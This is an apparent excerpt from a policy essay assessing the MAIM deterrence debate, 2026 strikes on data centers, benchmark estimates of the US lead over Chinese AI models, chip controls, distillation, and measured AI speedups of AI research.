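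Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. States can explain their worries as the technology develops, and if talking fails, they can use a mild first attack to show the other side that it has gone too far.

That last point is realistic about how states behave, but it means an attack may be the first clear message. The target then has to work out whether a spoiled training run was a warning, an accident or the start of a war. Secrecy makes this harder, and sabotage can't serve as a warning if nobody notices it.

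It is also hard to see what a rival is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The US might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might count chips carefully but miss a new algorithm that makes them far more productive. Arnold points to DeepSeek's R1 model, which senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they hadn't expected.

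Arnold thinks China can monitor American AI projects more easily than the US can monitor Chinese ones, because American labs have weak security and an open society gives spies more room. Chinese companies make monitoring easier by publishing models, but they also have close ties to a government that is free to hunt for spies. Deterrence that depends on each side monitoring the other might therefore restrain the US more than China.

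Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that frightened governments would make mistakes anyway. But a doctrine of preventive attack makes mistakes more dangerous, because a government that misreads the evidence already has plans to act on it. Their better answer is that fear of sabotage gives both sides a reason to accept inspections.

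Abecassis finds this circular. A state needs inspections to know when its red line has been crossed, but it can obtain them only by threatening to attack when that line is crossed. It might instead have to threaten something other than the AI project, which other countries would see as blackmail. He would prefer to draw the line at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are much easier to monitor. That would stop advanced AI before it gets close to a recursion, but it would also delay the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for such earlier lines, so the two sides disagree less on this point than the titles of their papers suggest.

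### Delay and denial

Even a well-timed attack might not stop the project. Developers can restore a spoiled model from a saved copy and rebuild a destroyed data center. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. He reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the US and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. He calls this a limited sample.

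Whether a delay is enough depends on the length of the lead. In May 2026, Anthropic put America's lead at "at least several months". A six-month setback could erase that, but not a two-year lead. Russia is so far behind that no plausible delay would let it catch up. Sabotage also has to delay the leader more than the country behind it, because if both lose six months, the gap stays the same.

Rehman and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a state loses its project whether it stops to avoid an attack or goes ahead and suffers one. If the losses are equal, it might as well go ahead and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that never gives up, because the threat would force it to spend money on defenses and push it toward less dangerous methods. The losses are also less equal than Rehman and colleagues suggest, because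 a country that stays below the red line keeps a valuable AI industry, which an attack on its data centers could take away.

The critics also expect targets to become harder to hit. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground sites and training spread across many locations. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that without nuclear weapons neither country could strike the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the biggest data centers are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that the supply chain for AI chips is fragile. They add that protecting against all these weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort and greatly reduce competitiveness. They would also treat heavy fortification combined with a refusal to negotiate as evidence of hostile intent.

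This reply is convincing for a project that needs one giant site, but weaker against a country with enough spare computing power to lose a few sites and carry on. Such a country is also the most likely to be in the lead.

### Retaliation and the nuclear comparison

An attacker also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

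Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat to support their own case. They argue that a vague threat can deter, because American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. If they are right, the threat that protects the grid could also protect data centers and the power plants that supply them, which would make China less likely to enforce a red line of its own.

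Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They include a clear red line, a visible attack, a known attacker, and weapons that survive a first strike and can still devastate the enemy. In their view, MAIM either lacks these features or has them only doubtfully. Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test because nuclear deterrence punishes an attack that has already happened, while MAIM prevents a project from finishing. The saboteur therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike or even admit responsibility.

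This answers most of the list but does not resolve the instability. During the Cold War, a leader who was unsure about the enemy's intentions had reason to wait, because his own missiles would survive to retaliate. Under MAIM, the same uncertainty is a reason to attack, because waiting could let the rival complete its bid for dominance. Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", to which Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion begins with the state that seeks total dominance. Even if that is fair, sabotage in self-defense can still start a war.

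In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. A year later the US was at war with Iran, and Iranian drones had hit American data centers. If this is the model for MAIM, it gives little reason to hope that mutual sabotage would stay limited, though the war doesn't prove that preventive attacks always escalate, and Iran is much weaker than China.

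### Data centers under fire

Until 2026, claims that data centers were vulnerable rested mostly on argument. Then Iran struck data centers the day after the US and Israel launched their opening strikes. According to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), one Amazon facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later, and Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that customers had permanently lost data.

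In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* described damage to a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga from the second strike in two days. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reported that the attacks appeared to target Moscow's AI ambitions. That makes them the closest example so far of maiming in the paper's sense.

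These strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja on the physical question, since they show that drones can disable a large commercial data center for longer than the American lead over China may last. The Gulf repairs happened during a war, though, so a site in peacetime might recover faster. Frontier AI projects are also moving to much larger sites. The complex planned for Abu Dhabi would use 5 gigawatts, about 80 times as much power as the Kaluga campus, and disabling it would probably take a much bigger attack.

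The strikes also weaken the objection that attacking data centers is unacceptable. Wildeford and Delaney could fairly make that objection in 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that norms would adapt. Norms have since adapted, probably faster than either side expected, but only within wars that were already under way. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) explains that Iran wanted to answer military force with economic damage, and it hit American property in third countries. Ukraine did strike the territory of a nuclear power, but after more than four years of full-scale war with it. China would have to attack the American homeland in peacetime, over something the US had not yet built.

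There is less evidence that vulnerability deters anyone. Russia and Ukraine both had exposed data centers, and that didn't keep either from attacking the other's. MAIM involves a different claim, that fear of attack will restrain AI projects, and there is slight evidence for it in the Gulf. OpenAI had planned to take 20% of the Abu Dhabi complex but still hadn't signed a lease in mid-September, according to the MSN report. The company gave no reason, so the drones may not be the cause. In Euronews' *Why are data centres becoming military targets?* (2026), a UN adviser said that Europe's AI factories (its public computing centers for AI) should slow down.

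Other countries will draw the opposite lesson and strengthen their defenses. The Council on Foreign Relations article says governments and companies can take steps to reduce the risk from attacks. This makes sense for protecting bank or hospital records, but the same defenses around a frontier AI project would remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an American company's defenses are meant to protect its customers from drones or to protect its superintelligence project from China.

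### Whether governments think this way

A threat deters only if governments on both sides take it seriously, and Mazarr sees little sign that they do. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr writes that Chinese experts don't foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need no special theory to prepare attacks on a rival's technology, because that is their job. Some plans therefore probably exist, but they deter a rival only if it believes that leaders would use them.

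Delaney's review, from December 2025, gives explicit odds. He puts about 70% on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the US backs down to avoid a world war:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

He describes the 25% as the chance that this dynamic slows AI by six months or more. But his second premise already includes a delay of that length, so by his own definitions the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the US also gives in.

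That leaves a 58% chance that the American project avoids such a delay, roughly twice the 28% chance of surviving sabotage inferred from Hendrycks and colleagues. If a six-month delay were enough to end the lead, Delaney's figures would give Aschenbrenner's early project odds of about 40%. The odds might be higher, because a two-year lead could survive the delay. They could also be lower, because Delaney counts only attacks by China and suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack.

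Mazarr thinks the approach is designed for the wrong danger. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and a working product. He wants the US and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, keep watching each other closely, and disperse and harden their data centers. Frelinger and Mueller, in their 2026 proposal for getting through the transition to AGI, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

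If Mazarr is right about the pace, d is low and China has little reason to attack. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, d is high but k is low, because rivals won't wait. Either way, American dominance is unlikely. Dominance would require a lead that becomes decisive before other countries understand what is happening or can respond, a possibility Wildeford and Delaney also raise. A Manhattan Project announced to Congress would make such a surprise much harder.

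## How large the US lead is and how fast it leaks

The odds that the US is ahead (a) and that it keeps its lead (k) have so far come mostly from the wording of the four documents. Test results up to December 2026 provide a direct check on a and a partial check on k. American models have been ahead of Chinese ones at every date since 2023, and in 2026 they led by about four to eight months. America's advantage in chips should have produced a longer lead, but Chinese labs have found several ways around their chip shortage.

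### The gap in months

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by April, about eight months behind the American frontier. It used item response theory, a method from exam design that treats models as students and tasks as questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

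1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. By this measure, China's DeepSeek V4 was about level with an American model eight months older, OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

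Epoch and CAISI use similar methods and some of the same benchmarks, so their measures aren't fully independent. But CAISI also uses a private software test that it built, and it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

Two more estimates cover the summer of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American one from the previous December. A month later, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The blogger scaling01 used early test results to place it on Epoch's scale in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

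| Chinese model | Date | Months behind | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | about 4 | Epoch AI's scores |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | about 8 | Epoch AI's scores |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01, on Epoch AI's scale |

The first two rows are inferences from the scores and release dates Epoch publishes. Both models scored slightly above the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chinese models therefore made almost no progress on this index in the second half of 2025, while the best American score rose by about seven points.

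The gap was longer in mid-2024, at about 15 months according to the US–China Commission's evidence. Most of the narrowing had happened by January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models with the best closed ones and finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 that month. Since then it has shown no clear trend, shrinking when a Chinese lab releases a strong model and growing until the next one.

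### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests can change the estimated lead by several months. DeepSeek says in its own technical paper that V4 trails the frontier by three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's estimate is longer mainly because of tests that DeepSeek didn't report. On CAISI's private software test, for example, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* likewise finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models trail by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide.

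Percentages are even less reliable, because they measure how far Chinese scores fall short of American ones, which depends on how hard the test is. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a shortfall of 3%. On the private software test, the two models were 44% apart.

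Kimi K3 had the best claim to have caught up with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the top American models at coding the visible parts of websites and upset officials who had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the new gap at perhaps three to five months. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 got about 39% right on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some American models got close to 90%.

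K3 was also well behind in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government testers tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. K3 never took full control through any of them, while the best models succeeded on 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Hacking ability matters more for this contest than web design because Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months could be decisive relies on it.

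By December the rankings looked much worse for China. The testing company Artificial Analysis had made its index harder in late October by adding real software projects, research tasks and more private tests. Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先* (2026) reports that in the latest edition Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks 12th. Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old tests. Much of the fall therefore came from the new tests, which probably exposed weaknesses the old ones had missed. The index doesn't convert points to months, so the best measured estimates of the lead are still those from the summer.

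### What public models hide

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but the strategic lead depends on the best models inside the labs. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and selected partners from April 7. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview. A comparison of public models in May would have left out a system that Anthropic had been using for almost three months.

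American labs have been holding back some of their strongest models because of their hacking abilities, and scaling01 estimates that more thorough safety testing may add another month of delay. Both delays make the true US lead longer than the gap between public releases. But Chinese labs have also begun to keep their best models private, as Anthropic noted in May, so the public gap could soon overstate the lead instead.

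The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. For Kimi K3, the backward-looking gap was about five months. But scaling01 expected Chinese models to take 8.6 to 11 months from April to match Mythos Preview, depending on whether Moonshot's own trend or the trend for all the best Chinese models continues.

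The two figures differ because American progress has sped up. Qi cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. A rival still improving at the old rate would need nine or ten months to make the progress Anthropic now makes in five. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lead measured in months stays the same.

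### The advantage in chips

The US is furthest ahead in compute. Anthropic's May paper cites the two most striking figures, both from outside studies. The first study compared Huawei's and Nvidia's product roadmaps and found that Huawei's chips would provide 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

Those figures cover two companies and leave out much of the compute each country can use. They omit the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves in the US. For China, they omit other Chinese chips, Nvidia chips already in the country, and any chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent. The second study compares the countries and estimates that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. China would then have about 8% of the two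 countries' combined total. Because this estimate assumes tighter restrictions, it overstates the US advantage under the current rules.

US chips are also much better. In a paper published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags an Nvidia chip from 2022. Feith and Anthropic both argue for controls, and any figure for 2027 depends on companies delivering what they have announced. But the gap is large enough that the US would still be ahead even if these estimates were far off.

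Chinese companies complain of the same shortage. "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening," Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told a Beijing conference in January, according to GovConWire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China's AI Push*. Some of this may be lobbying. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought such warnings were meant to persuade Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia chips. Moonshot's decision in July to stop accepting new subscribers, which UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* attributes to a lack of compute, is harder to explain as lobbying.

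Chinese companies also have less money to invest. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year. The five biggest American spenders expected to average about $140 billion each in 2026.

At the tenfold yearly progress inferred from *Situational Awareness*, a country with equally good algorithms and R times as much compute is ahead by

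log₁₀(R) years.

An 11-fold compute advantage is worth a lead of about 12 months. If China had to rely on Huawei alone, the advantage would be 25-fold or 50-fold, worth about 17 or 20 months. The measured gap of five to eight months corresponds to an advantage of about three- to fivefold, so Chinese labs are performing as if they had several times more compute than the 11-fold estimate implies.

Part of the difference exists because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and part comes from efficient Chinese engineering. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. That cost advantage is harder to maintain at the frontier, where a task on Kimi K3 costs $0.94, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rest of the difference comes from leaks.

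### How the lead leaks

Smuggling is the best documented leak. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The case fits Amodei's argument that large-scale smuggling is hard to hide, since prosecutors found it. But if the charges are true, it also shows that a lot can get through before anyone is caught. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

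Chinese companies can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad, because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This could be the easiest leak to close, because a large data center is hard to hide and its owner usually wants to keep buying American chips.

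Distillation gives a rival some of the benefit of American compute without the chips. The most valuable training data is now records of a strong model working through a long task. In Qi's example, a model studies a large body of code, finds a fault, runs tests, and revises its plan when they fail. A weaker model can learn from thousands of such records. In February, Anthropic reported that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It reported a larger campaign in September. The accusations rest on Anthropic's own investigation, and Qi notes that the Chinese companies haven't publicly confirmed all the details.

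Nobody outside those companies knows how much distillation has helped. Starting around August to October 2025, Chinese labs improved faster than American ones on the old Artificial Analysis index, which could reflect more copying. But scaling01, who points this out, also lists explanations other than copying: following is easier than leading, developers can train for the abilities the index tests, and the comparison picks out the two fastest-growing Chinese labs. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is a widely accepted technique and that Washington is treating it as theft for political reasons. Distillation is common, but the stronger complaint is about fraudulent accounts. Even there the law seems unsettled, since Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that such attacks are illegal.

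There is much less public evidence for the leak that worries Aschenbrenner most, the theft of secrets or weights. Anthropic's list of how Chinese labs keep up includes smuggled chips, foreign data centers and distillation, but not stolen weights, which the company had strong reason to mention. This omission is weak evidence against theft, because a victim may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. The test results add a little more evidence, since a lab that had stolen the weights of a leading American model could have matched it at once, and no public Chinese model has done so on all the tests. But a government that had stolen weights might keep them for its own hackers.

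### Looser on chips, tighter on copying

President Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's newest, but Egypt Independent reported that Beijing had not yet officially allowed companies to import it. Huawei's latest chip still trails the generation that the H200 improves on, so large imports of H200s would add more to China's compute than the same number of Huawei chips would.

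The government has become stricter about distillation. Besides the White House memo, there are bills in both chambers of Congress, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint system to counter distillation, and Anthropic added new technical limits after its September discovery.

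It is too early to measure the effect. Chinese models fell in the rankings soon afterward, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests at almost the same time. A fair check would compare Chinese progress before and after September on a fixed set of private tests.

### Self-sufficiency, power and talent

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Beijing's hesitation over importing the H200 gives this some support, since the likely reason is that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers. If Beijing thinks foreign chips slow its industry down, an American ban gives Chinese chipmakers some of the protection Beijing wants for them.

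Anthropic replies that China was already trying as hard as it could. China's Made in China 2025 program and national chip fund both began years before the controls. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that imported chips would slow self-sufficiency and called the effect of getting them "huge, really huge". The results so far support Anthropic's argument. Chinese makers still lack the most advanced chipmaking machines and can't make enough high-speed memory. The technology consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent that Chinese AI developers "can't get the volume" they need from domestic suppliers, partly because the controls also cover chipmaking equipment.

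The two sides are partly talking about different dates. Controls that speed up Chinese chipmaking by a few years would hurt the US little if powerful AI arrives by 2030, as Amodei expects, but a good deal more if it arrives around 2040.

Chip controls don't affect China's talent, energy and data, which CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as enough to rival American developers. Cheap power is especially useful to a country with inferior chips, because it can afford the electricity to run more of them, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. If China solved its chip problem, power would become the main limit on both countries, and China builds power plants much faster than the US. The US would then have to keep its lead through better algorithms, which are the easiest part of that lead to copy or steal.

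### Scoring the forecasts

Aschenbrenner forecast that "unless we lock down the labs very soon", China would be able to steal the key algorithms and match US capabilities. He expected the important breakthroughs to leak by mid-2026. The labs did not tighten security to the standard he wanted, yet in July 2026 the best Chinese model was still about five months behind. The forecast was wrong about the date, at least for public models, though he could argue that the most important breakthroughs are still to come.

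Aschenbrenner was right that the American lead would leak, but most of the documented leakage is through customers rather than theft. Guards, vetted staff and sealed data centers would stop a spy, but not a customer who gives a false name and asks Claude to fix some code. Labs can prevent that only by monitoring their customers or by keeping their best models to themselves. Chips have also held China back more than Aschenbrenner expected. He thought they would matter less than power, and he wrote in *Situational Awareness* that there was at least "a very reasonable chance" that China would make 7-nanometer chips at large scale within a few years.

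His default forecast, that Western labs would be "well ahead" in algorithms by a factor of perhaps ten or 100, was too high. The measured gap amounts to a factor of three to five, even including the American advantage in chips.

These results justify a somewhat higher value for *a* if there is no early government project. The earlier estimate of 0.6 assumed a 75% chance that theft would let China catch up. If that chance is 50%, *a* is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85, or about 0.68. This raises Aschenbrenner's overall odds of dominance only from about 16% to 18%, because the other two factors limit them.

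The Commission used "neck and neck" to describe four technologies together. The phrase was wrong for AI in 2024, judging by the Commission's own evidence, but became more accurate within months, when R1 appeared. In March 2026 the Commission's analyst Luong wrote that both countries had a number of organizations "competing near the edge of AI capabilities", which is fair if "near" allows for a gap of half a year. The Commission's forecast that China was unlikely to catch up in mass-producing the best AI chips has held up well. The value of 0.7 for *a* inferred from that forecast now looks low, and 0.85 would fit the record better.

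Anthropic claims that better policy could extend the US lead from several months to between 12 and 24 months in 2028. It is too early to check this, but the lower end is plausible. An 11-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of about a year if Chinese labs can't make up the difference by copying, and the forward-looking gap to Mythos Preview was already close to a year.

A 24-month lead would require a 100-fold advantage at the same conversion rate, far more than the 11-fold advantage in the study Anthropic cites. Even the forecast for Huawei in 2027 implies a lead of only 20 months, and that assumes Chinese labs have no other chips. To reach 24 months, the US would also need its lead in AI research to compound, with better models producing better algorithms that China couldn't copy.

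## Whether a lead in AI would become dominance

A 24-month lead would require compounding, which is also the main reason to think a lead could be decisive. The four documents depend heavily on d, the chance that a surviving lead is decisive, but offer little evidence for it. Aschenbrenner relies on the Gulf War, and Hendrycks and colleagues mostly assume it. For a lead to be decisive, three things must happen before the rival catches up: the gap in AI ability must become very large, the leader must turn it into usable power, and that power must overcome the rival's nuclear weapons.

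### How a fixed lead can cover a growing gap

When AI speeds up AI research, each month of lead contains more progress. If a rival stays L months behind a leader whose research runs at s times its old speed, the gap between them is

s × L

months of progress at the old pace. At the old speed, a six-month lead is worth six months of progress. At five times the speed, it is worth 30. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later, so a rival half a year behind would face roughly the difference between those two models.

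This example assumes that the rival also speeds up, but only once its AI is as good as the leader's was six months earlier. If both sides sped up on the same day, the gap would stay at six months of progress at the old pace, which the rival could now make in about five weeks. If the rival never sped up, the gap would reach 54 months within a year. A lead therefore widens only to the extent that the leader's AI helps its researchers more than the rival's AI helps theirs. Chinese engineers can use coding agents too, so the rival can buy some of this help.

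### The speedup measured so far

The best evidence on s comes from the evaluation group METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three.

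The estimate depends partly on how METR analyzed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the 1.9-fold speedup Qi cited is based on scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

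METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speedup, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

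Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.) Still, METR took no payment and has publicly criticized the company. Its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's estimate and its wide range both deserve considerable weight.

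In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Overall progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling it without faster growth in compute requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about ten times, compared with the 12 times that Anthropic employees informally report.

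Cotra thinks the effect could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But her model also shows why it might not. If we extend the model and assume that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, making overall progress five times as fast would require algorithms to improve seven to nine times as fast. Researchers would have to work about 50 to 80 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI might speed them up that much, but a tenfold speedup would fall far short.

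OpenAI's figures show how uneven the help is. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Research task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
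| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Watching training runs for problems | Not given | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | Not given | 25% (August–October) |

OpenAI cautions that the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. In September, it also wrote that AI research has many possible bottlenecks, and that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as OpenAI's measures of agent use.

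A survey in the November report suggests a much smaller gain in labor than Cotra's figure. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If 60% of the team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply labor by about 1.7. That figure is inferred from a hypothetical question, and Anthropic may use its models better than OpenAI does. Still, self-reports that differ this much are weak evidence for either figure.

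Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress has accelerated on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The US was not the only country with such models for long, because the Chinese company DeepSeek soon released R1.

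### What copying does to the gap

A follower that copies learns more when there is more to copy. Suppose the leader's research runs at speed s and the follower's own research at speed f, and the follower also closes a share c of the remaining gap G each month by copying. The gap then changes by

dG/dt = (s − f) − c × G.

If the follower doesn't copy the leader, the gap grows for as long as the leader is faster. Copying makes the gap level off at (s − f)/c, because the follower gains more from each month of imitation as the gap widens. The table covers one year, starting from a six-month gap, with the leader moving at five times the old speed and the follower at the old speed.

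| Share of the gap copied each month | Gap after a year, in months of old-pace progress | Lead in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 11 |
| 10% | 30 | 6 |
| 20% | 19 | 4 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 |

These rates are illustrative. If the follower copies 10% of the gap each month, it is still only six months behind, but the gap in ability has grown fivefold. A constant lag in months therefore doesn't show that the follower is keeping up in ability. If it copies half the gap each month, even a fivefold difference in research speed barely helps the leader.

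The leader can reduce copying by keeping its best models private, which would prevent competitors from distilling them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so the models that matter most for research are already the hardest to imitate. But a lab earns no sales revenue from models it keeps private, and it still has to compete with other American labs. Secrecy also doesn't stop people who already know the algorithms from passing them on, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that the company thinks a competitor could learn something valuable just by reading about its methods.

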